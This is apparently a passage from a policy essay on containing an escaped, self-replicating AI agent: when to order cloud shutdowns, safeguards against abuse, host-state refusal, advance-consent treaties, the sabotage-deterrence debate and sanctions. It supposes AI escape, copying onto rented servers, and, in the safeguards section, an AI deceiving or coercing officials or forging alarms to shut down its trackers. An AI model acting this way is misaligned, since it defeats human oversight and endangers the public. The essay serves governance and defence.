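Whoever has the authority must also decide when to use it. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $L$ the loss if nobody acts, $a$ the share of that loss that a shutdown would avert, and $C$ the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worth ordering when

$$p \times L \times a > C$$

Suppose an uncontrolled agent would cause $1,000 billion of damage, a shutdown of several cloud regions would avert half of it, and the shutdown would cost $10 billion. The threshold is then

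$$p > \frac{10}{1{,}000 \times 0.5} = 2\%$$

If exactly 2% of alarms are real, 50 shutdowns would cost $500 billion and the one justified shutdown would prevent $500 billion of damage. The policy would therefore break even despite 49 false alarms for each true one, so officials who wait until they are fairly sure would wait much too long.

The result depends heavily on the estimated loss, which is the number experts dispute most. The threshold rises to 20% if the loss would be $100 billion and falls to 0.2% if it would be $10 trillion. Governments should agree on rough figures for different kinds of escape before an emergency, because during one each side will choose the figure that supports what it already wants to do.

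Officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose one more day of investigation would show for certain whether the alarm is real, but would cut the share of damage they could still avert from 50% to 25%. In billions of dollars, acting now is worth $500p - 10$ on average, and waiting is worth $240p$, since they would pay for a shutdown only if the alarm proved real. Acting now is better when $p$ is above about 3.8%. Between 2% and 3.8%, an immediate shutdown would be worth its cost, but a day of investigation would be worth more.

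This calculation leaves out how people react to false alarms. After ten unnecessary shutdowns, cloud companies would look for ways to avoid the next one, and a government might lose an election long before the forty-ninth. The 18-day loss of Anthropic's models in June gives some idea of the reaction. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders who had been using the models and angered Europeans. Shutdowns that affect fewer customers would therefore be very valuable, even if they averted a little less damage.

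### Safeguards against abuse

A power to order shutdowns on a 2% chance of danger is easy to abuse, because officials can be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still say they followed the rule. A government could switch off a critic's or rival's servers and call it a false alarm.

The June order shows what can happen without safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the reported flaw was minor and also present in other companies' public models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models, and was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless". The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Officials may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot check them because the order and evidence are secret.

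A better law would define what triggers a shutdown, such as confirmed copying of model weights to machines outside the operator's control, and would require evidence from someone other than the agency giving the order. These requirements could also protect against deception by the AI system. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, and an agent that could forge an alarm might get officials to shut down the systems tracking it.

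The law should also give officials milder options than a complete shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the United States for lacking proportionate remedies. During an escape, such remedies might include suspending particular accounts or limiting outgoing traffic.

Emergency measures need an end date. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both houses have not approved them by then. For a cloud region, a 72-hour limit would be more reasonable, with each extension requiring a new decision and new evidence. Such a short limit could let containment lapse before neutralisation is complete, so renewal has to be quick when responders can show that copies remain.

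A judge can review the order after it is issued. Under Britain's surveillance law, a minister can approve an urgent hacking warrant alone, but a judicial commissioner must examine it within three working days and can cancel it. A similar rule would let responders act in minutes but require officials to explain their decision within the week. The reviewer should judge the order by the evidence available at the time, because with a threshold of 2%, most justified orders will turn out to have been unnecessary.

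Compensation would make shutdowns easier for innocent businesses to accept. If a hospital's software supplier loses $5 million in a shutdown because an agent had rented a server in the same building, it has borne that loss for everyone else's safety. A public fund, financed by a levy on AI developers, could reimburse the supplier whether or not the alarm was real. The operator that lost control of the agent should get nothing unless the order was unjustified. The responding agency should not have to pay from its own budget, because its director would then hesitate to order a necessary shutdown.

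### Why a host state might say no

A government can refuse without being malicious. In the example above, suppose the servers are all in one small country, which would bear the whole $10 billion cost of the shutdown but only 5% of the damage from an uncontrolled agent. For the world the threshold is 2%. For the host state it is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.05} = 40\%$$

If the alarm has a 10% chance of being real, the world needs the shutdown, but the host state loses by agreeing to it. If other countries promised to pay $9 billion of the cost, the host state would gain from agreeing whenever the chance was above 4%, so it would agree out of self-interest. Paying is likely to be cheaper and faster than any form of pressure, so responders should try it first.

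Some governments will refuse even if they are offered money. A government may distrust the evidence, particularly if it comes from a rival's intelligence agency. It may suspect that foreign responders want to look through its servers. Its own military may have captured a copy of the AI and hope to use it.

One state's refusal can also weaken other countries' reasons to shut down. Suppose the surviving copies would reduce the share of damage averted from 50% to 5%. The chance of a real escape needed to justify a shutdown elsewhere would then rise from 2% to 20%, so at a 10% chance the other countries would no longer find their own shutdowns worthwhile.

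### Consent in advance

Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that has validly consented to an act cannot claim that the act violated its sovereignty. States could consent to shutdowns in advance. The United States and Liberia made a similar agreement in February 2004 on boarding ships suspected of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. If one country asks to board a ship under the other's flag and gets no answer within two hours, it may assume permission.

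An AI agreement could work the same way. After a verified alarm, the host state would have perhaps an hour to suspend the listed servers itself or give reasons for objecting. If it did neither, responders from an agreed list of countries could suspend the copies remotely. The agreement would limit the responders to certain actions, such as stopping a process and saving a sealed copy of the disk for a neutral party to inspect. Much broader powers would scare governments away.

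Advance consent would also simplify the law, because a state that had promised to cooperate and then refused would be breaking a treaty. Other parties could respond with countermeasures without having to argue about what duties states have in cyberspace. But a government that changed its mind could still block access to the servers by disconnecting the responders or sending soldiers to guard the building, and the governments most likely to do this may never sign the treaty.

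### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists would threaten a rival's AI projects directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. It argues that if any state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, by means ranging from quietly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. Other governments have reason to intervene because the state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of a very powerful one, which would endanger its rivals.

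To keep this from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how their responses would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build the centres far from cities.

MIRI's essay on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which gives its author's view rather than the institute's, argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects would often fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests making fully automated AI research the trigger for sabotage, but rivals would find such research hard to monitor. Companies are automating research in small steps, none of which is an obvious moment to attack. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they would need inspections to know when the threat applied.

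The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can return to a saved version of their model. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Delay may not deter a state. Suppose a project would cost 20 more to finish and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage cuts the chance of success from 80% to 30%, the expected gain is still 10, so the state carries on. Rivals would have to push the chance below 20% to change that. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place, because outsiders can see more at that stage and have more time to respond.

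Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. They also think there would be time to interfere, since automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence under most forecasts. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on defences, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

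Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that states would prefer inspections to constant sabotage, so the threat of sabotage could lead to a verified agreement. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but that example weakens their claim about inspections, since the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the bombing.

MIRI's essay seems right that a red line nobody can monitor is a weak basis for deterrence, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments may attempt sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But their argument is mostly about training projects, which need huge, fixed data centres. After an agent escapes, its copies may be running on scattered rented servers. Destroying one data centre would leave the copies elsewhere running, and it would end any chance of the host state helping to find them. Attacking a nuclear-armed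 state could also be more dangerous than leaving the agent running.

Bombing would also be much harder to justify legally than remote deletion. Countermeasures must not involve force, and necessity cannot excuse aggression. A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but it is doubtful whether an agent acting for no government can commit one. The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is no precedent for bombing a site inside another state, because the wreck lay outside anyone's territory.

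### Sanctions for refusing to cooperate

Sanctions could still put pressure on a government that protects the agent's servers, since it can quickly reverse its refusal to shut them down. The sanctions would penalize the government for obstructing the response, so other governments could agree to them without first settling who caused the escape.

States can usually end aid, refuse visas or stop selling chips without breaking any legal obligation, so they don't need to justify these penalties as countermeasures or acts of necessity. If a penalty would break a trade agreement, they would need either an exception in that agreement or a wrongful refusal by the host state, which could justify the penalty as a countermeasure.

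UN sanctions may be too slow to contain an AI system that is copying itself. The Security Council banned trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, which is exceptionally fast for UN sanctions. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, it would grow 256-fold in four days. The first UN sanctions on Iran took four years. Sanctions can also fail once they are in place. The trade ban did not get Iraq out of Kuwait, and a military coalition drove its army out the following February.

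Sanctions can act within an hour only if the host state expects them when it makes its decision. In the example of the small country, a 10% chance of a real escape means that the shutdown would save it $2.5 billion on average and cost it $10 billion. Refusing is therefore worth $7.5 billion. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that others will really impose the sanctions, they must threaten it with a loss of more than $25 billion:

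$$\frac{7.5}{0.3} = 25$$

If the sanctions were automatic and certain, $7.5 billion would be enough. This is another reason for an AI agreement to copy the Iran deal's snapback rule.

The agreement should also punish an unjustified refusal even when the alarm was false. If states punished only refusals that ended in disaster, the host state in this example would face sanctions in one case out of ten, and the threatened loss would have to rise from $25 billion to $250 billion. Few countries could bear such a loss, and other states would rarely want to impose it.

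Pressure on companies may work faster. A cloud company with customers in many countries could lose far more by protecting one server than by suspending it, and its engineers can act without waiting for diplomats. The host state can try to stop the company from complying. China and the European Union, for example, both have laws that can penalise companies for complying with certain foreign sanctions. A treaty should exempt emergency shutdown requests from those laws.

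Other states can meanwhile protect themselves by blocking the host state's traffic at their own borders. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets each member suspend communications with another country, completely or in part, if it immediately informs the other members. Blocking traffic would slow the spread of copies and put pressure on the host government, but it would also cut off ordinary people and do some of the damage of a wider internet shutdown.

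How well sanctions or an internet cutoff would work depends on the country. North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that new ones would threaten little, but it reaches the internet through only a few links in China and Russia, which those two governments could close quickly. A large trading economy has far more to lose from sanctions, but the countries imposing them would suffer too. Such an economy would also be harder to disconnect because it has many more cables.
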